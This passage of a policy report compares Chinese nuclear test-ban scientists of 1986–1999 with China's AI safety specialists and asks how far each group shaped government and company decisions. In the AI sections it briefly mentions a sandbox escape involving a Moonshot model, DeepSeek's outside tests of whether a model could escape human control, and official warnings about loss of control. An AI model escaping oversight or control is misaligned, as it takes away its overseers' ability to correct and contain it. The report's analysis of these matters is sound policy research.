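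The diplomats built up their own expertise more slowly. The foreign ministry did not open a separate arms control department, the one that now coordinates its AI policy, until autumn 1997. The department had four divisions, including one for nuclear issues, and it grew while the rest of the ministry was shrinking. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), Gill and Medeiros take this as a sign of how important the subject had become in Beijing. But China had signed the test ban treaty a year before the department opened, so the department can't explain the signature. Its first head, Sha Zukang, had led the Chinese side in the test ban talks.

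### What a test ban would cost China

At the October 1988 meeting, Hu Side explained why he saw little value in a treaty that banned only large tests. In a hydrogen bomb, a small fission bomb called the primary explodes first and sets off a much more powerful second stage. Hu said that the primary was the main problem for designers and that it usually had a yield below 10 kilotons, the force of 10,000 tons of TNT. A 10-kiloton limit would let them keep testing the part they most needed to test, and even a 1-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He wanted the superpowers to instead limit the number of their tests to between one and three a year.

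Hu's physics was sound, but his proposal also suited China. China carried out 45 known tests in just under 32 years, or about 1.4 a year. His limit would have cut the superpowers' testing to roughly China's rate without requiring China to reduce its own.

A complete test ban was a much bigger threat to China. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715. Scientists can use data from old tests to help check by computer whether ageing warheads still work, so the countries that had tested most would find it easiest to stop. Chinese strategists also worried that the United States might build effective missile defences, which would make it harder for a small arsenal to deter an attack.

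The Chinese designers still wanted to develop smaller and lighter warheads, which would later allow China to put several on one missile. They also wanted safer ones. Hecker's team concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads were apparently not designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off by accident at a single point. When the United States turned towards a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the government to begin a second accelerated series of tests.

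### The talks of 1994–1996

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in January 1994. After a year, the draft contained more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Each nuclear power was trying to protect its own arsenal. Britain and France wanted to keep the right to carry out safety tests in exceptional circumstances, but dropped this demand in 1995, according to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations.

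China wanted an exception for "peaceful nuclear explosions", the use of nuclear devices for jobs such as large-scale excavation. Designers can learn much the same things from these explosions as from weapons tests, so the exception could have let testing continue in the guise of peaceful work. China also objected to parts of the plan for verification and inspections. Gill and Medeiros think these demands helped slow the talks and give the laboratories more time.

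The laboratories used that time to test. In early 1994 Du Xiangwan told Hecker that China would certainly sign the treaty, but only after a few more tests. Hecker returned in October to visit CAEP in Mianyang, and learned much later that his hosts had set off a nuclear device at the Lop Nur test site that week. China tested six times in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate. The number is seven if two devices exploded at once on 8 June 1996, as Hui Zhang argues in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*. Zhang also finds that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had thought.

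Nuclear testing hurt China diplomatically. Japan suspended its grant aid to China after the May 1995 test. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site at Lop Nur, lodged formal protests. After France finished its last series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop nuclear testing after one more test. It then quickly dropped its main objections to the treaty. It settled for a clause that lets a later conference review the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. China conducted its last test on 29 July and announced a moratorium within hours.

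Zou's 1998 account, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, describes two demands that China held to until late in the talks. China wanted protection against abuse of on-site inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only after every country able to test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. It largely got both. An inspection needs 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member executive council, and the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The ratification rule has had the larger effect, because several of the 44, including India and China itself, have never ratified, so the treaty is still not in force. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature.

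### Who won the argument in Beijing

The military and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign a treaty, though they did not oppose one in principle. Gill and Medeiros take the phrase from a 1997 paper by Sun Xiangli, a physicist at IAPCM. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that the treaty would help restrain other countries and give the Chinese economy a more peaceful setting to grow in.

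Gill and Medeiros conclude that the leaders accepted the ministry's argument and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. But the weapons scientists had a good deal of influence over when China signed. By 1993, when China publicly promised to work for a treaty by 1996, the leaders had probably decided in principle to sign. The laboratories then tested at their fastest sustained pace for almost three years. Hecker, drawing on Zhang, reports that the tests achieved "breakthroughs" in lighter and safer designs, and that the final test demonstrated an explosive less likely to go off by accident.

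The specialists were also not simply on one side of the debate. Zou worked for the military, yet in January 1994, the month the talks began, she published an article calling a complete test ban "an inevitable development". Someone who understood both the weapons and the diplomacy could tell the generals that they had only a few years left to test, which was probably more useful to them than another argument against the treaty.

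### Did the experts change anyone's mind?

Political scientists disagree about why China signed. In "Learning Versus Adaptation" (1996), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard distinguished two ways a government can become more cooperative. Its leaders may learn, changing their basic beliefs, for example by deciding that an arms race makes everyone less safe. Or they may adapt, keeping their beliefs but finding that cooperation now serves them better. Johnston saw more adaptation than learning in China's arms control policy.

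His book *Social States* (2008) looked more closely at how taking part in international institutions changes a government. Its officials may copy how others behave, seek praise and avoid shame, or be genuinely persuaded. He treated the test ban mainly as a case of praise and shame, because China accepted a real limit on its weapons for little material reward. Japan's aid cut complicates this explanation a little, but Tokyo withheld only grants, and most of its official funding for China came as loans.

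Evan Medeiros gives more weight to U.S. influence. His book *Reluctant Restraint* deals mostly with Chinese exports of nuclear and missile technology, where the United States had more to offer and to threaten. For example, in October 1997 China promised in writing to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, which allowed President Clinton to put into effect an agreement on civilian nuclear trade with China. But in an article on the test ban, Medeiros and Bates Gill found that pressure from many countries mattered most. They also found that China's leaders justified the decision by national interests and showed no sign of a new belief in shared security.

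Zou's explanation is closer to the official one. She wrote that signing fitted China's long-standing support for abolishing nuclear weapons, its policy of never using them first, and its need for peace while the economy grew. As a serving officer, she could hardly have written that China gave in to foreign pressure, so her account is more useful as evidence of which demands China fought for than of why it signed.

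The three main explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experts persuaded the leaders | Officials change their view after a technical briefing and keep to it when nobody is watching | Zhu came to doubt the military value of nuclear weapons but still advised more tests |
| China cared about its image | Concessions come when China is publicly isolated, even if they are costly | China made its main concessions after it became the only country still testing |
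| The United States applied pressure | Concessions follow a particular American threat or offer | Clear for nuclear sales to Iran, weak for the test ban |

The debate over peaceful nuclear explosions is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the scientists' talks persuaded China. Panofsky argued against such explosions in the talks, citing American and Soviet failures, and he believed this probably helped China accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had disagreed with Panofsky, changed his mind, but he credited his own conclusion that the explosions would cause unacceptable pollution. The Chinese delegation in Geneva was still defending peaceful explosions in 1996. If Panofsky had convinced Beijing by 1992, the delegation was probably using the issue to gain time.

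Richard Garwin, another American participant, went further and listed China's signature of the test ban among the achievements of the talks. He and Panofsky had worked on the dialogue for years, so they had reason to judge it favorably. Records of what Chinese leaders heard before they decided to sign could show whether the talks influenced them, but Wang points out that the archives are mostly closed.

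On the available evidence, concern for its image best explains why China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. But its leaders also needed assurance that the arsenal would remain reliable without further tests, and only the weapons scientists could give it with authority. Without such specialists, China might have signed later, or on worse terms for everyone else.

### How the laboratory exchanges ended

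The scientists' talks helped make practical cooperation possible. In July 1994 the US State Department authorised American weapons laboratories to work with their Chinese counterparts. Hecker had hoped for broad scientific exchanges, but officials in Washington limited the programme to subjects such as protecting nuclear materials, controlling exports and verifying treaties. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how sensors, locks and accounting systems could guard nuclear material.

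The programme collapsed the following year. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. An official panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah then concluded, more cautiously, that China had obtained secret information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the US government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before abandoning them. Few people in Congress listened, and American officials strongly discouraged contact. The Chinese government cut off the American weapons laboratories for several years.

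In 2004 Hecker and Hu Side tried to restart the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, the military's leading voice on arms control, wanted a letter from Washington saying that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would have agreed to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The wording mattered in China because the Cox report had hurt the weapons scientists there too. Many Chinese believed its claims, and even friends and relatives of scientists whom the state had honoured as heroes suspected them of relying on stolen designs.

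Washington never sent the letter, and full cooperation between the weapons laboratories never resumed. Work on nuclear security continued with China's civilian institutes, and CAEP scientists kept meeting American academics. Hecker most regrets losing the early discussions on warhead safety and verifying a test ban, which he thinks could have given later official talks a better start. He helped create the programme and naturally thinks highly of it, but his account also shows how little protection it had. A dispute that began with satellite launches ended contacts that had taken two decades to build.

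### What the treaty did not prevent

China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A Chinese commentator writing in China Daily (2014) blamed the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and was sure that China would ratify if the United States did. In October 2025 the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department repeated that China supports the treaty's aims (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry*, 2025). That month President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2026).

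In February 2026 the US government accused China of secret nuclear tests. In New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, a former American official calls the charge "highly credible", partly because a country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The ability to hide a test doesn't prove that China conducted one. Hecker treats the charge as unconfirmed and doubts that such small tests would give China more sophisticated warheads.

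The treaty does not limit the number of weapons, and China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to about 600. The US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and China gives this as its reason for refusing three-way talks on reductions. In another 1996 article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston judged that China could already double or triple its forces. Whether it did would depend on its nuclear doctrine, resources and arms control commitments, and on American decisions. The growth since then suggests that the commitments were too weak to restrain China once the other conditions changed. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, goes further and calls China's nuclear restraint a "myth".

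The specialists share some responsibility for China's missile buildup. China would find it harder to build the missiles it is now adding without the smaller warheads they tested before it signed the test ban. Still, Hecker thinks the ban will make it hard for China to field warheads much more advanced than those it tested in the 1990s.

Unofficial talks have not filled the gap. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on a separate nuclear dialogue with Chinese experts. The agency stopped funding it in 2019 out of frustration that Beijing still wouldn't agree to official talks, according to a review by CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The experts' advice doesn't always favour negotiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a later meeting in Shanghai where one Chinese participant thought it was too late to avoid an arms race. Officials summarised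 the Chinese experts' views for senior leaders, and the Union thinks they probably contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks with Washington.

### How the nuclear experts score

The scores below use the signs of influence and independence set out at the start and cover 1986 to 1999, when the group was strongest.

| Indicator | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: official statements reflect their concerns | China's 1993 promise to work for a treaty by 1996 | High, though diplomats share the credit |
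| Influence: new instruments they helped to create | Two accelerated test series, the scientists' group, training in arms control physics | High |
| Influence: decisions that involved a loss | Continued testing despite protests and lost Japanese aid, then an end to testing | High for the first, moderate for the second |
| Independence: appointments and money | State employees who needed military approval for talks | Low |
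| Independence: unwelcome findings | A few papers written at American universities, mostly after the decision | Low |
| Independence: open disagreement with Beijing | Real disputes inside the government, little in public | Low |

The score for costly decisions is best explained by China's continued nuclear testing. On the scientists' advice, leaders kept testing through two and a half years of test-ban negotiations, while neighbours protested and Japan withheld money. The scientists were highly influential, and they used much of that influence to get more tests before the ban. The end of testing is weaker evidence of their influence, because the weapons laboratories wanted to continue and the foreign ministry argued hardest for stopping.

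They owed this influence mainly to their position in the nuclear weapons programme. Zhu could reach the top leaders because he had helped to build the bomb, and no outsider could check his judgement of how many more tests China needed. Foreign contacts mattered less to the group's authority at home, though they taught it what other countries were likely to propose and trained its younger members.

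The low scores for independence describe what the experts could do in public, and they had more freedom in private. Hecker was surprised that in 1994 CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and scientific partnerships himself, as long as no foreign officials took part. Although Zhu had spent his career making nuclear weapons, he told the Americans at a 1991 meeting in California that people had exaggerated their military importance. But this was close to China's official view that such weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack, so he could say it without contradicting Beijing.

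## Does their advice change what the government and companies do?

China's AI safety specialists can't cite a case of influence as clear as that of Zhu Guangya and his colleagues, who asked for more nuclear tests and got them. But Xi Jinping has used the specialists' vocabulary in his speeches, and in the second half of 2026 several Chinese companies opened their models to outside testers or limited what the models could do.

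### Whose words are the leaders using?

Experts deserve some credit for a leader's phrase if they used it first and the leader had no obvious reason to arrive at it alone. "Human control" meets only the first condition. In 2021 Xue Lan's advisory committee called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi used almost the same words at the World AI Conference five years later, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in DigiChina's forum on the speech that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. It can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, so Xi could have reached the phrase on his own.

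"Loss of control" is more specific. In the same speech, Xi said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American group that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, quotes the line in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of encouraging Chinese statements. Arcesati knows of no earlier speech in which Xi applied the term to AI specifically, though Xi had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. The experts clearly raised it before he did. Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement on the danger in July 2025, and TC260 made preventing loss of control part of a governing principle that September. The foreign ministry's English summary of the speech doesn't include the phrase.

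Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offers a different explanation in the same forum. She thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. As the models caught up, the leaders had more reason to show that they shared the world's concerns. This explains the timing better than persuasion does, because the experts had been giving similar warnings for at least three years. But the leaders still needed language to express those concerns, and the specialists had already developed it. One AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me", according to Graylin and colleagues.

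Earlier Party statements are harder to trace to experts. Experts did give advice before the Third Plenum of July 2024. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing that March, and Xue and Yao's article in *Science* came out in May. But officials had been using similar language for years. China's national AI plan of 2017 already called for monitoring AI anquan and giving early warning. In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared the technology to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". Zeng and Zhang may have influenced each other, or both may have picked up ideas that were common at the time.

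The Politburo session of April 2025 was the leadership's first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. At the session, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a formula he repeated in Shanghai in 2026. CnAISDA's founders had proposed early warning of catastrophic systems two months before the session, but Xi's wording is closer to that of the 2017 plan. The leaders also had their own reason to discuss AI, since DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January. The scientist who briefed them, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, came from outside the main safety institutions.

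Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven officials, had also raised the subject at Davos that January. He said that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) opened its summary with his warning. Safety researchers make the same argument about races, but the argument also suited a government that wanted the United States to stop restricting its access to chips.

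On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Zeng had given the United Nations much the same warning three years earlier. However, the article may express only the journal's view, and it didn't call for slower development.

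### Which duties exist, and who enforces them?

Xi's list in Shanghai covered laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China has measures of each kind, but very few require companies to look for frontier risks.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, and to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure. It does not specifically require developers to test their models for deception or for helping with weapons. The first national standards on AI security came out in final form the same year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that they concentrated on current harms, as the drafts had. The final standards still left out the long-term risks that Ng had seen disappear from TC260's documents in 2024.

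A general AI law could go further. Lawmakers seemed in no hurry to pass one in 2025, but officials have recently announced plans for legislation that would cover the whole life cycle of AI, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Scholars already have drafts ready. One updated draft added protection for whistleblowers, which would matter if an employee knew that a company had hidden a bad test result. Comparing any final law with these drafts will be a good way to measure the scholars' influence.

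Monitoring is mostly voluntary. Concordia AI runs the most regular public monitor of frontier risks, but it has no official power, and companies choose whether to take CAICT's tests. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines are early-warning thresholds for developers, but no Chinese agency has publicly adopted them as a trigger for action. A standard now covers how to respond to AI incidents. Regulators can already order a Chinese chatbot offline, but they can't do the same for copies of an open model.

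Asia Society argues that in talks between China and the United States, leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what happens next. The argument applies equally inside China. The specialists have helped write many of the documents such a process would need, but officials have not yet given anyone the authority to run it.

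### Has the government accepted a loss?

The most promising candidate for a policy shaped by the institutions' advice is a set of export controls that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help people find software flaws. It cites the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure. If Beijing adopts the draft, some Chinese companies will lose foreign business.

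The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use the model online through the company's own servers. Safety specialists would approve of this distinction, since they recommend stricter limits for open-weight models. But it also suits officials who want to keep Chinese know-how at home, since online customers never receive the technology. AsiaOne presents the proposal as part of Beijing's rivalry with Washington, and Arcesati had wondered in July whether this kind of restriction would come from concern about safety or about technology leaks. No published account connects the proposal to safety experts' advice. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models, so the economic loss may be modest.

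Elsewhere the government has kept its economic goals. Under the AI+ plan, it wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lee. No official has publicly proposed lowering these targets for safety reasons. If nearly every device had an agent, any mistake or attack would reach much further.

Beijing also rejected calls to slow down AI development. The foreign ministry's spokesman dismissed them on 14 September in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, notes that Amodei had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A Chinese official could hardly have welcomed that argument whatever Chinese scientists had advised, so the rejection is weak evidence that Beijing ignores their advice. President Trump was no keener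 to slow down, and Lee reports that he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy".

The clearest case of outside advice changing a Chinese AI rule came in 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China loosened its generative AI rules after scholars and companies objected. The objections were reasonable, and the change also helped an industry that the government wanted to promote. But nobody has yet found a case in which safety specialists persuaded Beijing to accept slower growth.

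### Why have companies begun to hold back?

Companies have moved further than the government. Thorbecke describes most of the steps below as signs that leading Chinese developers are taking safety more seriously.

| Company | What it did in 2026 | What it gave up | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety checks | Two weeks | Fear of misuse, perhaps with expert advice |
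| Moonshot | Left hacking data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Some ability to find and exploit flaws | Regulators and customers |
| DeepSeek | Hired outsiders to check whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Little, as far as outsiders can tell | Unclear |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page safety report on Hy4 with outside tests | Some secrecy | Reputation |
| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | Staff and money | Unclear |
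| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its flagship and kept a stronger version closed | Some outside developers | Mostly commercial |

Z.AI's delay is the easiest to connect to the experts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI had signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and it was probably already working with Concordia AI on the framework the two published in November. These ties make expert influence plausible, but there is no public evidence that an expert asked for the delay.

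Z.AI also released its weights after only two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. The delay can help defenders repair some flaws, but attackers can then download the same model. Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, so its warning also served to advertise the model.

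Holding back from AI that improves itself would be a much larger sacrifice. The scientists in Beijing wanted humans to approve each case of self-improvement. Z.AI hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Its co-founder Tang Jie has said that self-improvement will require international cooperation to be safe for the whole world. He may sincerely hope for that cooperation, but the company is going ahead without waiting for it.

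Moonshot made a more lasting change by removing cyber-related data from the material it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping the model's general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Leaving out the data is a better safeguard for an open model than training it to refuse, because users can remove refusals fairly easily but would have to teach the missing skills themselves. However, the word "absolute" means that if a competitor released a better hacking model, Moonshot could match it and still be consistent with its stated aim.

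Regulators may have prompted the limits, which Moonshot announced eight days after Beijing proposed its export controls. The company probably made the decision before the draft came out, because developers choose training data early, but it may have known that controls were coming. Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter controls and had met major technology companies.

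A less dangerous model may also have been a way for Moonshot to protect its foreign sales. Graylin found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on customers abroad. Moonshot had been involved in both the British sandbox escape in August and the American accusations of copying in September. Its decision matches what safety specialists recommend, but commercial pressure is enough to explain it.

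DeepSeek is harder to judge because it keeps so much private. A source told the *South China Morning Post* that the company tests its models for frontier risks, but according to Lee, it doesn't publish the results. Unpublished tests can still change a model before release, but outsiders can't check whether they do, and other developers can't learn from them. DeepSeek's decision to hire an outside evaluator for V4 Pro is therefore a real change, and it would be a bigger one if the company agreed beforehand to publish whatever the evaluator found.

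Competition limits what a worried employee can do. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, published a personal essay in September about the "cruel arms race" in AI. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He also wrote that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. He is only one engineer, but his distrust suggests that Chinese companies may listen more to a warning from Tsinghua than to one from San Francisco.

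ByteDance's department is worth watching because it could last beyond a single release. Its influence will depend on whether its head can delay a product that the business side wants to launch. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision, so its stronger closed model shouldn't count as evidence of expert influence.

At the July conference, Graylin found that developers generally treated safety as complying with rules and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Most of the steps in the table came later, so either companies' attitudes changed within a few months or they expected new rules and prepared early. If they were preparing for rules, they still see safety as compliance, but specialists can influence them by helping to write those rules.

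### Are the experts gaining ground?

The Carnegie Endowment sees the people behind CnAISDA as policy entrepreneurs, who promote an idea until officials adopt it. It reported in June 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing more in AI. The same researchers were more cautious in AI Frontiers that October. They noted that the Third Plenum had called for a supervision system but that China had so far built a platform for meeting foreigners. They also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments had fulfilled them.

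Triolo was more hopeful after the 2026 conference. He called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and saw it as a sign that foreigners should take China's safety community seriously. He also thought Chinese institutions had decided that frontier AI needs specialised safety bodies and were now working out how to divide the work.

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on competition with China, thinks the specialists have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She describes a contest between control and speed, with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC both favoring control. No comparable ministry backs the people who worry about a model deceiving its makers.

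Her best evidence is an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026 in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen named six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slowing AI down. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also reports that Chen saw AI as a threat to China's political regime.

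Chen's priorities are probably better evidence of official thinking than a scientist's speech, because he runs the intelligence service and can act on them. But we would expect a security minister to put political security first, whatever the rest of the government thought. The CAC, whose magazine carried Chen's essay, also supervises TC260, which makes it one of the specialists' main routes into policy. Lee acknowledges that the two camps overlap and that the latest framework recognises loss of control as a risk.

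Geopolitechs was even more sceptical in September 2025, finding that academic debates about AI seemed to have little influence on policy. Some officials also appear to think they could deal with a dangerous system by force. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* article by Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to shut it down, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. That might work for a model in a Chinese data centre, but not for a Chinese open-weight model running on thousands of computers abroad. The specialists would need to convince officials of this before asking them to accept burdensome limits.

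Lee wrote before Moonshot announced its limits and before Tencent's report and the *Qiushi* article appeared, so her evidence doesn't cover some of the change. But none of these developments gave the specialists power over a ministry, so her account still explains who makes decisions better than the Carnegie researchers' account does, though theirs is more useful for understanding where new ideas come from.

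The experts' best chance of influence may be to present loss of control over AI as a Chinese problem. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) compares AI safety with climate change, which he thinks Chinese policymakers came to take seriously in the late 2000s and now fight for its own sake as well as for energy security. He argues that they must likewise see AI safety as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. Thorbecke similarly argues from self-interest that a Party that wants control over everything has little reason to tolerate machines that escape it. Both arguments are plausible, but climate change was easier to see as a domestic problem because China was already the world's largest carbon emitter, whereas the best-known accidents with AI agents so far have involved American models.

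### How they compare with the nuclear experts

These scores use the same three indicators of influence as those for the nuclear experts.

| Indicator | Nuclear experts, 1986–1999 | AI safety specialists, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements reflect their concerns | High, though diplomats share the credit | High since July 2026, though leaders had their own reasons |
| New instruments they helped to create | High | Moderate, because most instruments on frontier risks are voluntary |
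| Decisions that involved a loss | High for continued testing, moderate for the end of testing | Low for the government, low to moderate for companies |

The two groups score about equally on official statements, which are the weakest sign of influence. The nuclear experts could cite a public promise to work for a treaty by a specific year, while Xi's call to prevent loss of control had no deadline. But Xi made the call himself in front of foreign leaders, and he named the danger the specialists worry about most.

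The AI specialists have written more documents than the nuclear experts did, but Zhu's group obtained two accelerated series of tests, with devices, staff and dates. A TC260 framework can influence hundreds of companies, yet a developer that ignores its pages on deception faces no penalty. The moderate score would rise if the planned AI law made testing of frontier models compulsory and gave a body such as CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory the right to see models before release.

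The nuclear experts had far more influence than the AI specialists on decisions that required sacrifices. The nuclear experts got their tests even though testing hurt China diplomatically. At most, the AI specialists helped bring about a two-week delay and one company's decision to make its model worse at hacking.

Lack of time explains only part of this. Xue's committee published its norms in 2021, so the AI specialists have had about five years to influence policy. Zhu and his colleagues began working on arms control after 1986 and got their first accelerated series of tests before 1992. But they were asking for more of something the government already wanted, whereas a safety specialist who advises against releasing a model is asking for less of what it wants. The AI specialists would have a comparable success if a ministry stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a model because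 the Shanghai laboratory had found it dangerous.

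## How freely can these experts speak and choose their work?

China's AI safety specialists can warn in public that AI might wipe out humanity, object to a draft rule and publish poor results for Chinese models. But nobody at the six bodies appears to have openly opposed a position the leadership had already taken. The state controls most of these experts' careers, so it is hard to tell how many would speak differently if they could.

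### Who appoints the leaders and pays the bills?

MIIT controls CAICT, and city governments fund the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories, so a director who embarrassed them would risk losing funding or his job. Control is less direct at Tsinghua. Xue Lan is dean of the AI governance institute, but Yang Bin, a senior university official, chairs the committee that manages it, according to a Xinhua report of December 2026.

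| Body | Who has power over its leaders | Who pays | Boldest thing it has done in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Shanghai city government | Reported that most models it tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion |
| BAAI | Beijing city government | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Helped host the 2024 meeting that agreed on red lines |
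| CAICT | MIIT | Mainly the state | Showed how often Chinese open-source models write attack code |
| Tsinghua centres | The university and the Party | A state university | Yao's warning that humanity could be eliminated |
| CnAISDA | Its members, reportedly under the planning commission | No budget of its own in 2025 | Proposed early warning of catastrophic systems |
| Concordia AI | Its founder | Undisclosed | Ranks Chinese and American models by name |

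Directors of state-funded laboratories have spoken openly about AI's risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, as heads of BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, among the Chinese scientists who have spoken out most about safety. Their funders evidently tolerate such warnings, at least while the laboratories keep developing AI.

It is harder to judge how freely the experts choose their research, because there is no record of studies that nobody dared to propose. The Shanghai laboratory has published no risk results for its own models, and CAICT left biological weapons out of its main safety report even though its president had stressed the danger. Nobody has shown that an official ordered either omission.

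Chinese law stops researchers from telling most foreigners about undisclosed software flaws. Companies also have a strong reason to put political content first. Lee explains that they worry less about a future danger than about a violation that could cost them business now. A company's safety team may be free to study deception but still spend most of its time on questions regulators will ask.

### Money for researchers outside the system

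A researcher who wants to work outside a university, company or state institute has few options. Nick Corvino, a ChinaTalk writer, found that independent researchers had almost no money, which he attributes to limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time jobs. Nobody has published a figure for how much money these researchers receive.

According to the best available figures on Chinese giving, cited by EconoTimes, charities and similar bodies received about 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion, roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. Even a tiny share of that would support many safety researchers, but the figures don't separate out AI safety. Companies gave more than three-quarters of all donations, so a Chinese safety group seeking a large donor might well end up asking a firm with an interest in AI.

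Foreign money is difficult to use. An American foundation that wanted to pay two researchers in Beijing to study deception for a year would have to register an office in China or find a Chinese partner to file the project with the authorities. In the second case, the money would pass through the partner's bank account. Even without a Chinese donor, the researchers would depend on an established institution willing to act for them. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also states that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership.

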